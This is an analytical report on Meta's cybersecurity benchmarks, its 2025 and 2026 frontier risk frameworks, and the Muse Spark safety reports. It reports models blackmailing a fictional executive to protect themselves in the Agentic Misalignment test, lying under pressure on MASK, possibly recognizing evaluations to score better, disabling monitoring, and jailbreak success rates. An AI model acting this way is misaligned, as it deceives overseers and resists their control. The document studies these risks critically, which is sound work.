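The new tests in CyberSecEval 4 measure how well models help defenders. Meta released the first, AutoPatchBench, in April 2025 (Meta, 2025). It requires a model to repair 136 real bugs that researchers had found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input until it crashes.

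A patch can stop a crash by breaking something else, which makes repairs hard to check. AutoPatchBench first checks that the patched program still builds and no longer crashes on the original input. It then fuzzes the program for ten more minutes and compares its behaviour with that of a human-repaired version.

In Meta's trial run on 113 of the simpler bugs, models produced patches that passed the first check about 60% of the time, but only 5% to 11% passed every check. Even those figures overstated the models' success. Security experts reviewed 12 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed every check and accepted only five.

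The security company CrowdStrike (2025) announced the second new part, CyberSOCEval, with Meta in September. It tests whether models can do the work of the teams that monitor an organization's computers. For *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran malicious software in a closed environment, recorded what it did and wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the records. Another 588 questions are about published reports on hackers and their methods.

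A question can have several correct answers, and the model must choose all of them and no others. Models got 15% to 28% of the malware questions right and 43% to 53% of those about the reports. Random guessing would score under 2% on either set.

Llama models drafted the questions, and human experts then edited them. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour Llama models. They say the terms of use for other companies' models restricted their choice of model.

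These tests are useful to security teams, but they are weak evidence of whether a model is safe to release. A model with a low score isn't much help to defenders, but it could still help attackers. Zuckerberg's later argument for open models relied on defenders using them well. The 2025 models were still poor at repairing code, though current ones are probably much better.

SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticizes CyberSOCEval, CyberSecEval 3 and two benchmarks from other organizations for failing to measure what matters to defenders. SentinelOne competes with CrowdStrike in selling security software, so it isn't a neutral judge. But Deason and colleagues also accept in their CyberSOCEval paper that multiple-choice questions are an imperfect substitute for real security work.

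### Merits and limits of a published test suite

Because Meta published CyberSecEval, outsiders could find flaws in it. Google showed within two months that version 2 understated what models could do, and Hariharan and colleagues could find the misleading comments because the test items were public. Neither group needed Meta's permission to run the tests or publish the results.

Others can also reuse the suite at little cost. Meta has run version 4 on Llama 4 and on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any of those companies could repeat the comparison. Even Hariharan and colleagues, who criticized the coding tests, considered Meta's work a useful contribution to a new field.

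But Meta still chose which risks to test and how to interpret the results. CyberSecEval has no score at which Meta must withhold a model. In its papers, Meta often compares Llama with rival models instead, concluding for example that Llama's phishing risk was no greater than that of models already available. This comparison is relevant to how much danger one more model adds, but if every company reasoned this way, all their models could become more dangerous together.

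Meta also provides some of the remedies. For insecure code, it recommends Code Shield, a filter that uses the same detection rules as the test. A model with Code Shield switched on should do very well on the test almost by definition, since the filter removes the code that the test would flag. The filter and the test would also miss the same insecure code. The results for Llama Guard, another Meta filter, are more informative. Meta reported that it cut Llama 3 405B's help with attack requests by about half, but that it also blocked 10% of innocent requests when it filtered both requests and answers.

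Public tests can end up in training data. Bhatt and colleagues warned in 2023 that models might have trained on the open-source code behind some test items. They labelled the code's origin so that developers could leave it out of training, but this only works if developers do so. Meta has also suggested using AutoPatchBench's tools to reward models during training. This may well make models better at repairing code, but a model trained on the benchmark's own bugs would get a misleadingly high score.

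Generating new test items with a program, as version 2 does, reduces this problem but doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy. Google got full marks on the buffer overflow tests in the year they came out. Newer benchmarks are much harder. CyberSecEval 2 used programs of about 100 lines, while ExploitGym, as Anthropic describes it, uses 898 vulnerabilities from real software, including the Linux kernel.

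### What Meta uses in 2026

Meta now relies on CyberSecEval much less. For Muse Spark in April 2026, it used the suite's two tests of insecure code, which date from the first version. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* reports that the model did about as well as its competitors on these tests.

Meta measured attacking ability mostly with tests made by others, including Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. Meta added a collection of competition problems, some of them its own. It also gave the model a command line, Python and up to 24 hours for most problems, which were much better conditions than Llama 3 had in 2024. On Cybench, it measured success over up to 30 attempts.

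One of the main objections to CyberSecEval is that Meta designed the test its own model had to pass. Using tests designed by others removes that objection, but Meta still decides which of them to run and what result is acceptable under its own risk thresholds.

Public tests made by others can leak too. When Meta checked Muse Spark's answers for cheating, it found a few cases in which the model had used published solutions, and it marked those answers wrong. Private tests avoid this problem. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the firm tested the model on two private problem sets, one of which requires multi-stage attacks. Because Irregular doesn't release these problems, outsiders can't rerun its tests the way Google reran CyberSecEval 2.

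## Meta's risk framework, from the 2025 version to the 2026 revision

In February 2025 Meta published the Frontier AI Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Meta said this kept a promise it had made at the Seoul summit. On 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark, Meta replaced the rules with a longer document called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

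Meta called the revision "significantly updated and more rigorous". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained that Meta had backslid on its commitment to pause. Both views have some merit. The 2026 rules cover more models and require Meta to publish much more, and the change to the pause commitment is smaller than it looks. But some of the numerical limits are lenient, and nobody outside Meta has power over a decision.

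### The 2025 framework

Meta began with six "catastrophic outcomes" it wanted to prevent. Three involved cyberattacks or fraud, and three involved chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta wrote threat scenarios describing how someone could use a model to help cause it, and listed the abilities the model would need.

For example, one outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group of these people becomes able to do complex laboratory work. To enable this, a model would need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts.

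Meta included an outcome in its framework only if there was a plausible route to it, the damage would be vast, existing tools did not already make it possible, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to undo. These conditions kept the framework manageable but left out harms that build up slowly.

The most serious rating, critical, depended on whether a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta took this to mean that the scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this standard would have excluded nearly every model. If two companies each had a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, neither model would be rated critical, because the amateur could use the other one.

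If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it and let only a few experts use it. A model was high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario without making the scenario possible. Meta would not release such a model and would limit access to a core research team. A model below that level was moderate risk, and Meta could release it. Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature.

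The rule about stopping also had an odd procedure for models that crossed the critical threshold. Meta would pause and check whether any other barriers remained between the threat scenario and the disaster. If so, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which could then drop from critical to high. There was some logic to this, since completing one step of an attack is not the same as completing the attack, but it let Meta change the criteria after a model had met them.

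In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework covered only misuse by people and left out models that escape human control. Zach Stein-Perlman, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, thought the threshold for the cyber outcomes was very high and the commitments were very general.

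Meta later issued version 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute dates to 14 July 2025. Its changes are unclear because Meta's change log goes straight from the February 2025 original to the 2026 revision. They were probably small, since Meta still calls version 1.1 the first iteration and the 2026 text the second. The chemical and biological outcomes in version 1.1 also match the ones Stein-Perlman listed from the original.

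### Which models the 2026 rules catch

The new version keeps the three thresholds but changes how a model reaches them and what Meta does next.

| Threshold | 2025 test | 2025 measure | 2026 test | 2026 measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
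| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |

According to the change log, "substantially contribute to" replaces "uniquely enable" as the main test for both upper thresholds. This overstates the change to the high threshold, which already depended on significant uplift. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome, and it is hard to tell whether that is a lower standard than significant uplift.

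The new test for the critical threshold is clearly stricter. A model can now be critical because of what it could contribute before release, for instance if someone stole its weights or if it acted on its own inside Meta, even if a competitor's model could do the same. The old test remains only as a second way for a model to become critical.

Meta also fixed a related problem that the change log doesn't mention. Under the 2025 rules, an outcome counted only if people could not already achieve it with "existing tools and resources", which might include other companies' AI models. As those models improved, more dangers would have stopped counting. The 2026 version compares the outcome with what people could do without any general-purpose AI.

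However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still allows the old comparison, because the control group may use "existing AI models". Suppose amateurs' plans for an attack score 30 out of 100 with only the internet, 55 with a rival's model and 58 with Meta's. Meta's model adds 28 points over the internet alone but only 3 over the rival's model. Meta could report either figure as the uplift, and the smaller figure would make almost any model look safe once a similar model was on the market.

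OpenAI avoids this problem in its rule for high biological and chemical risk, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so a competitor's chatbot can't make OpenAI's model look harmless by comparison.

The framework also now covers more of Meta's models. The 2025 appendix defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones, although the introduction also included models that match them. Llama 4, which was behind the best models of its time, probably met neither definition. The 2026 rules apply to any new model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas, and to any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Meta's best model should therefore fall under the rules even when competitors have better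 ones.

The 2026 revision adds loss of control as a risk area, which answers the Center for AI Policy's objection. Meta wants to avoid losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it afterwards. A model might undermine safety tests by recognizing them and behaving better, and might prevent monitoring by disabling the software that watches it. But Meta sets no thresholds for models that copy their own weights or acquire money and computing power, although it had agreed in 2023 to test for self-replication. It lists these abilities as subjects for further research, along with nuclear weapons and AI-controlled machinery.

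The 2026 revision broadens the cyber outcomes in one way and narrows them in another. The 2025 version described an automated break-in at a company with excellent defences, whereas the defences now need only be typical for that kind of target. But the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", a term Meta does not define.

Meta also promises that before it releases a model's weights, it will train the model further in the relevant subjects to estimate how capable others could make it. Meta did not report doing this for any of the Llama models. It also promises to withhold some of its safety tests from the teams that train the models, so that those teams can't tune a model to pass them.

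The 2026 revision improves most on disclosure. For each frontier release, Meta will publish a report with its risk ratings, test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying the model. It also promises to describe how much access outside evaluators had and to explain redactions where it can. The 2025 version said only that Meta planned to keep sharing relevant information through model cards and papers, and the safety section of the Llama 4 card was still nearly empty.

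However, Meta only has to publish these reports "in a timely manner", not before release. It could therefore put Muse Spark Open's weights online in October 2026 before the full evaluation report was out. Meta also plans to assess the risks of models it uses internally, but it will send summaries of those assessments to the authorities "as appropriate" and does not promise to publish them.

### Whether Meta dropped its promise to stop

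The new labels look like a retreat. "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta states in the change log that it can now proceed at every threshold if it has reduced the risk enough.

In practice, the old rules permitted this too. Under the entry for high-risk models, Meta was to reduce the risk to moderate, and it could sell moderate-risk models. Stein-Perlman read the original that way in his post. The ban on developing critical-risk models likewise lasted only until Meta found adequate safeguards.

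The new rules still contain something close to a pause. Meta will continue developing a critical model only if it has finished its risk assessment and shown that the safeguards in place reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta acknowledges that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". If Meta follows that text, work on the model stops until the safeguards are ready. Because more models can now reach the critical threshold, the new version might lead to more pauses than the old one.

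But the summary table in the same document is vaguer. It allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable". Meta also removed the explicit instruction to pause while it investigates. An executive under pressure to keep training could justify it more easily under the 2026 wording than under a heading that said "Stop development".

The limits on access also became looser. Under the 2025 version, only a small number of experts could use a critical model and only a core research team could use a high-risk one. The new version requires "heightened access controls" at both levels but does not specify how many people may have access. For critical models, both versions require protection against theft only as far as it is "commercially practicable". That is a strange qualification, since it could let cost override security for the models whose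 theft would do the most harm.

Overall, Meta weakened its promise to stop, but by less than the new labels suggest. It also removed what was probably the worst feature of the 2025 rules, the procedure for moving the risk threshold after a model had crossed it.

### Ten attempts at a hacking challenge

The 2026 framework includes numerical limits, which the 2025 version did not. The most detailed ones concern hacking.

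Meta starts with what it calls simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable computer or solving a puzzle from a past hacking competition. It uses pass@10, the probability that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its hacking risk as moderate or lower and does not have to test it on realistic attacks. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and delays deployment until it has run the harder tests.

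A score of 75% sounds like a strong performance, but ten attempts make it much easier to reach. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

Solving 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75 gives p = 1 − 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 0.13, so a model that fails about 87% of its attempts can still reach the threshold.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@10 |
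| --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 13% | 75% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 97% |

This calculation assumes that all the challenges are equally hard for the model. If it always solved three-quarters of them and never solved the rest, its pass@10 and its success rate on a single attempt would both be 75%. With challenges of mixed difficulty, the average single-attempt success rate needed for a pass@10 of 75% is between 13% and 75%.

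Testers often make more than ten attempts, because the result of a single batch of ten depends heavily on luck. If a model solves a challenge twice in 20 attempts, ten attempts picked at random from those 20 have about a 24% chance (10/20 × 9/19) of missing both successes, so the estimated pass@10 is 76%. Two successes in 20 on each challenge would be just enough to trigger the harder tests.

Counting ten attempts is right because a single attempt can badly understate a model's ability, as it did in CyberSecEval 2. Holding back deployment until the harder tests are complete is also a good rule.

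The threshold is debatable. Meta lists Cybench as an example of simple challenges, but Cybench describes its tasks as professional level. A model could solve 70% of such tasks in every category, and Meta would still rate it moderate or lower without testing it on a realistic network. Meta presumably assumes that a model that fails that often couldn't carry out a complex attack. That may be true, but it would be easy to check, and some real targets have poorer defences than a competition puzzle.

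One of the rules also contradicts the others. Item 1 of Meta's list sends a model on to the complex challenges if it "achieves below established thresholds", which literally means that only weaker models would face the harder tests. Item 3 and the preceding text say the opposite. Meta probably meant that the model achieves the thresholds "established below", or the sentence lost a few words in editing. The mistake is unlikely to mislead Meta's own testers. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Contradictory rules make it harder to determine whether a developer has broken its framework.

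In the complex tests, a model counts as high risk if it succeeds reliably at realistic attacks. In one of Meta's examples, it takes over a corporate network of several computers at least once in ten attempts without setting off any alarms. In another, it produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. The condition about alarms seems too lenient, because a model that took over the whole network but triggered one alert would not meet it, even though real companies sometimes miss alerts or respond too late. For large-scale fraud, Meta gives no number and says it will set limits for each ability as it tests that ability.

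### Limits on refusals, lying and sabotage

Meta's chemical and biological limits concern safeguards. Meta sets no score at which a model's scientific ability becomes high risk. It judges this case by case, comparing the model's results with those of human experts where it can.

If a model exceeds moderate risk, Meta must show that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Meta's example uses BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio that includes questions relevant to making biological weapons. In that example, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% when testers apply a typical set of adversarial attacks, such as disguising the request.

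The 40% limit has two possible meanings. If it applies to each attack separately, an attack could succeed on 60% of the questions and the model would still pass. Someone who tried three such attacks on the same question would get a harmful answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), if the attempts were independent. But Meta may mean that the model must withstand every attack in the set on 40% of the questions. That would be much stricter. With five independent and equally effective attacks, each could succeed on only about 17% of the questions (0.83⁵ ≈ 0.4).

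Even on the stricter reading, a user who tries enough attacks could get harmful answers to most of the questions. Meeting the minimum therefore seems unlikely to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, as the framework requires. In Meta's defence, some answers are probably less dangerous than others, and filters outside the model may stop some of them. Meta also calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models, but companies tend to treat a published minimum as good enough.

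Meta uses two tests for loss of control, both of which measure how a model behaves under pressure. MASK checks whether a model will contradict what it believes when it has a reason to lie. Agentic Misalignment, which Anthropic designed, gives a model a job in a fictional company where it could protect itself or its goal by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. Meta requires a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment. If Meta scores the tests in the usual way, a model could pass despite lying in 60% of the MASK cases and acting harmfully in half of the Agentic Misalignment cases.

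These limits apply once a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can secretly carry out a malicious task alongside the one its user requested. They look very lax for a model with either ability. The scenarios are contrived to elicit misbehavior, so a 50% failure rate doesn't mean the model would misbehave half the time in ordinary work. But testing under pressure is meant to show what a model does in rare situations, and a company that gives a model access to its email will eventually encounter such situations.

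A very low rate of misbehaviour would not show that a model is safe either, because the model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Meta handles this problem better than it handles the scores themselves. It checks separately whether a model can recognize an evaluation and change its behaviour undetected. If Meta can't rule this ability out with reasonable confidence, it assumes the model has it, which rightly puts the burden of proof on the company.

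Meta doesn't explain how it chose any of these numbers. Publishing them is still an improvement on the 2025 version, since outsiders can now argue that 40% is too low and can check a model's results against it.

### Who decides

Under the 2025 version, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Under the 2026 revision, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate a model's danger before Meta applies safeguards. Meta's staff then assess the residual risk, which is the risk they judge to remain with the safeguards in place. After that assessment, one of the two officials can ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the model. One passage lets either official approve it, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

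Naming the decision-makers makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But the Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also controls the Director's budget and computing power. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg made Alexandr Wang Chief AI Officer and put him in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the Muse models. So the person who most wants a model to ship on time may also have the final say on whether it is safe. A conscientious official could handle that conflict well, but the framework doesn't give anyone else the power to overrule a bad decision.

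A separate internal governance team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and Meta is preparing a procedure that would let employees report violations anonymously and protect them from retaliation. All reports would go to that team and also to the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so an employee who thinks one of those two ignored a bad test result may hesitate to report it, even anonymously, if only a few people knew about the test.

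The framework gives the board general oversight of compliance, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it for giving the board no power over deployment. The independent directors' role in reviewing releases partly addresses this criticism, but Zuckerberg described that role only after the reviewers' evidence cutoff in early June 2026.

Outsiders have no fixed role in the framework. Meta will consult external experts "where appropriate" when it assesses risks, "where relevant" when it develops threat scenarios and "when appropriate" in red teaming. It makes two firmer commitments. It develops its tests of chemical and biological safeguards with external experts, and it says that threat modelling for some kinds of catastrophe will necessarily involve government officials. Neither the experts nor the officials can require a test or delay a release, and neither group has a right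 to see the results.

Meta can also change the rules by itself. It will review them at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think they are inadequate or that it isn't following them. The same two officials confirm each new version. Meta promises to use the change log to justify changes, but the entry for the 2026 revision only lists them. The public had no chance to comment before Meta used the new rules, because Muse Spark came out the day after the revision.

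OpenAI and Anthropic also judge their own models, but they involve more people. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which was still current in June 2026, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leaders may decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decision, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic's April 2026 policy calls for outsiders to review its risk reports and check whether it followed its own procedures, according to the Future of Life Institute. An outside review can't stop a release either, but it makes it harder for a company to misreport its results.

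Anthropic now promises less than Meta on pausing. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. They also thought OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements if a rival did. Meta's 2026 framework contains no such exception, although one reviewer believed every developer had one.

### How outsiders graded the framework

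Most published assessments cover the 2025 version. In December 2025, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy. Meta's framework had all nine, as did five others, but METR did not grade how well the policies covered them.

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%). The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

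The authors say their demanding criteria describe an ideal rather than normal practice. A company that adopted the best existing rule on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what a company wrote down, so a threshold can earn points even if it is far too high.

Meta had the best score of the twelve for modelling risks (41%), because it published concrete threat scenarios. It came second for analysing and evaluating risks (27%). But it scored only 15% for governance, below the median of 20%, with nothing for internal audit and 10% for external audit. The 2026 version would probably do better on governance, since it names the people responsible and adds procedures for incidents and complaints, but it would still earn little for audits.

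The Future of Life Institute is the only one of these graders to have assessed both versions. It gave Meta's safety framework a D+ in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and a C- a year later.

| Grader | Date | Version | Result for Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2025 | 2025 framework | D+ |
| METR | December 2025 | 2025 framework | No grade; all nine elements present |
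| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | 2025 framework | 21%, fourth of twelve |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Mainly the 2026 revision | C- |

Meta's improvement from D+ to C- is one step on the grading scale, and a change in how the reviewers judged could explain it. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C for their frameworks. The institute organizes this part of its index around SaferAI's categories, so its grades and SaferAI's are not fully independent.

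Its reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, as Stelling and colleagues had, but found the treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds. This criticism is fair for biology, where Meta gives no capability threshold, but less so for hacking, where it publishes a number and explains how it will use it.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All twelve companies, including Meta, scored zero. The 2026 framework doesn't make that promise either, so an outside firm's freedom to publish negative findings about a Meta model depends on its contract with Meta.

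## The Muse Spark reports and the outside firms Meta hired

Muse Spark was the first model Meta released under its 2026 rules. In a post on 8 April, the day of the launch, Meta announced the rules and a Safety & Preparedness Report on the model, but the published version of the report is dated 28 April. The report contains far more safety results than Meta had published for any Llama model, including several that reflect badly on Muse Spark.

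Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users before it had finished assessing it, which the framework allows. The chemical and biological safeguards were switched on, but Meta had run only preliminary tests before those users got access.

### Why Meta rated Muse Spark high risk

Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" afterwards.

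The first tests covered knowledge that ordinary scientists also use. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology problems, well above the expert baseline and Llama 4 Maverick's 26.1%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as Muse Spark. These results were not enough to determine the rating, because the same knowledge helps vaccine researchers and nobody knows what score would show that a model could make an attack feasible.

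Meta therefore built 44 more dangerous tasks with Faculty, a British AI company, and other specialists. Each task covers a step where a real attacker would probably get stuck. Experts wrote a marking scheme for every task, and Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average.

| Tasks at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
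| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and added a jailbreak prompt because even that version often refused. It gave the model no internet access or other tools, so the scores probably understate what the model could do. The grading, however, may have overstated the model's ability, since an answer can earn half the points and still leave out something essential. The experts had listed "critical failures" to catch such answers, but Meta set the lists aside because the experts disagreed about what belonged on them. The open-weight model in the right-hand column graded all the answers, including its own. A separate group of human specialists reviewed some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that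 the model could make an attack easier.

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack, so it chose the higher rating. A model that anyone can download had done almost as well, completing 29 tasks to Muse Spark's 30. The 2025 rules ignored outcomes that people could already achieve with existing tools, which would have given Meta an easy argument for a lower rating.

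The main gap is that Meta's list of chemical and biological evaluations includes no trial with people, though Meta used that method for Llama 3. The rating is based on experts' views of how much a good answer would help an attacker.

### The evidence for the safeguards

Meta relied on refusals, measures against persistent misusers, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time to reduce the risk. It published detailed results only for the refusals. Meta did not publish the full set of safeguards, to avoid "disclosure that would weaken its protections". That is a good reason not to explain how the monitoring works, but a weaker one for not reporting how often it caught a test attacker. Meta could also have let an outside reviewer read the full version, as Anthropic did with METR.

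The published refusal results are strong. Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the 501 prompts in BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75% for GPT-5.4. When Meta disguised the prompts with five standard attacks, refusal rates ranged from about 93% to 99%. The framework's example limits are lenient, at 80% without attacks and 40% with them, but Meta AI's refusal rates were well above both, so the leniency did not affect this release.

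Someone who tried all five attacks would do better than these rates suggest. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, the share of prompts on which at least one got past the refusal would be

1 − (0.992 × 0.980 × 0.949 × 0.926 × 0.972) ≈ 17%.

The true figure is probably lower, because the same few prompts may get through each time.

A bigger problem is that the five attacks didn't change after a refusal, as a real attacker's would. Meta said it planned to investigate attacks that adapt in this way. It had tried them on a broader set of prohibited requests, not specific to weapons, and another AI model persuaded Muse Spark to comply 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta ran that test without Meta AI's extra filters, so the weapons safeguards would probably hold up better. But the published evidence doesn't show how well they would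 hold up against a patient attacker, which matters most for a "moderate or lower" rating. Outside human red teamers also found a handful of jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most but not all of them before launch.

Meta added strict safeguards in this case even though they put it at a disadvantage in competing for users. The default version of Meta AI refused 30.3% of innocent cybersecurity questions, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark without the added defences.

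### The postponed assessment of new biological weapons

Meta's framework groups chemical and biological dangers into three outcomes. CB-1 is the spread of low- or medium-impact weapons to people with little or moderate skill. CB-2 is the spread of high-impact weapons, comparable to known ones, to experts. CB-3 is the development of new biological weapons by experts with extensive resources.

Meta concentrated on CB-1 and CB-2. It thought Muse Spark "may show similar risks for CB-3", but postponed a full assessment until a later deployment called for one. The delay was reasonable in April, because people could reach Muse Spark only through Meta's own apps, and a team designing a new pathogen would probably want to connect a model to specialist software. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) postponed the assessment again in June, for another model that was available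 only in the app.

In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, which lets them build the model into their own software. This looks like the kind of deployment Meta had been waiting for. In April, Meta had written that the model's skill with computational biology tools mattered most where the model could use those tools directly, and gave an API as its example. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) retains the high rating under CB-1 and CB-2, but its summary of chemical and biological risk gives no separate rating for CB-3. The omission matters more because a CB-3 assessment could have found a critical risk, for which the framework requires tighter security.

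### Hacking skills and a score just under the limit

Muse Spark did well enough on simple hacking challenges to trigger the framework's harder tests, which happens at 75% in any category. Given ten attempts, it solved 79.0% of the Cybench problems and 86.4% of Meta's own collection. On the harder tests, it found the flaw in 43.5% of CyberGym's real programs but completed none of the ten multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's private tests. Meta rated the risk moderate.

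Poor elicitation had undermined CyberSecEval 2, so Meta checked its CyberGym set-up by running Claude Opus 4.6 in it. Claude scored 72.2%, above the 66.6% Anthropic reported with its own tools. Muse Spark's lower score therefore seems to reflect the model rather than Meta's tools. Claude ran and debugged the programs, while Muse Spark mostly read the code and guessed.

Loss of control was the risk area where Muse Spark came closest to one of Meta's limits. It acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases in Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test, and Meta's limit is 50%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 51.4%, would have exceeded the limit.

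Meta announced the framework, with its 50% limit, on the day it launched Muse Spark. It had tested the model at regular intervals during training, so it probably had a good idea of the score by then. The framework doesn't explain why Meta chose 50%, and the public can't tell whether Meta chose the figure before seeing Muse Spark's results or set it afterwards to fit them. The choice may have been innocent, since 50 is a round number and the limit applies only to models with certain abilities, one of which Meta judged that Muse Spark largely lacked. Meta could have removed the doubt by registering the figure with an outside body before testing.

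The 2.3-point gap between Muse Spark's score and the limit is also within ordinary sampling error. With 300 independent runs, the 95% margin would be about 6 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2.3 points would take roughly 1,800 runs.

### The June and July reports

Muse Spark Contemplating, the subject of the June report, has several copies of the model work on a problem together and reason for longer. Meta reran only the tests it considered most relevant and kept the same risk ratings. Honesty under pressure on MASK fell from 89.1% to 82.5%, and the refusal rate on BioTIER from 98.0% to 95.4%, but both were still far inside the limits.

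Meta did not repeat the tests of autonomous hacking, mainly because users of the chat version could not connect the tools an attack would need. That reason was sound. Meta also argued that the new method would add little to hacking ability "for a given token budget", meaning a fixed amount of text for the model to read and write. But Contemplating uses a much larger budget, and Meta had found in April that a larger budget did the most to raise hacking scores.

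The report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated 9 July, the day the model came out, so the public did not have to wait for it as they had in April. The biggest change was in hacking.

| Test (average success per attempt) | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% | 95.0% |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| CyScenarioBench | 0% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |

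Meta could no longer rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 posed a high cyber risk before safeguards. In one passage, Meta went further and stated that the model "demonstrated" abilities at the high level. With safeguards, Meta again rated every risk moderate or lower. Declining to rule out a high risk was cautious, given how far the model trailed its rivals on the harder tests. It also made the release depend much more on the safeguards, just as outside developers became able to connect the model to their own tools.

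The score on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. If that reflects a real change in behaviour, Meta fixed a serious problem in three months, and the April result was worth publishing. The MASK score also improved, to 95.7%. But Agentic Misalignment is a public test, and a model can also improve its score by learning to recognize it. Over the same period, the score on tests of how well a model understands its own situation rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Either or both explanations could account for the drop in the Agentic Misalignment score, and these results aren't enough to tell which.

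Some other improvements are hard to measure across the two reports because Meta changed its tests. In April, Meta reported that adaptive attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 44.6% of the time in its version of StrongREJECT. The July report gives 25.2% for the same model on a test with the same name, and 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 81.7% to 51.0%, which suggests that the test had become easier to pass. The fair comparison is between the two Muse figures in the July report, and the drop from 25.2% to 0.5% is still very large.

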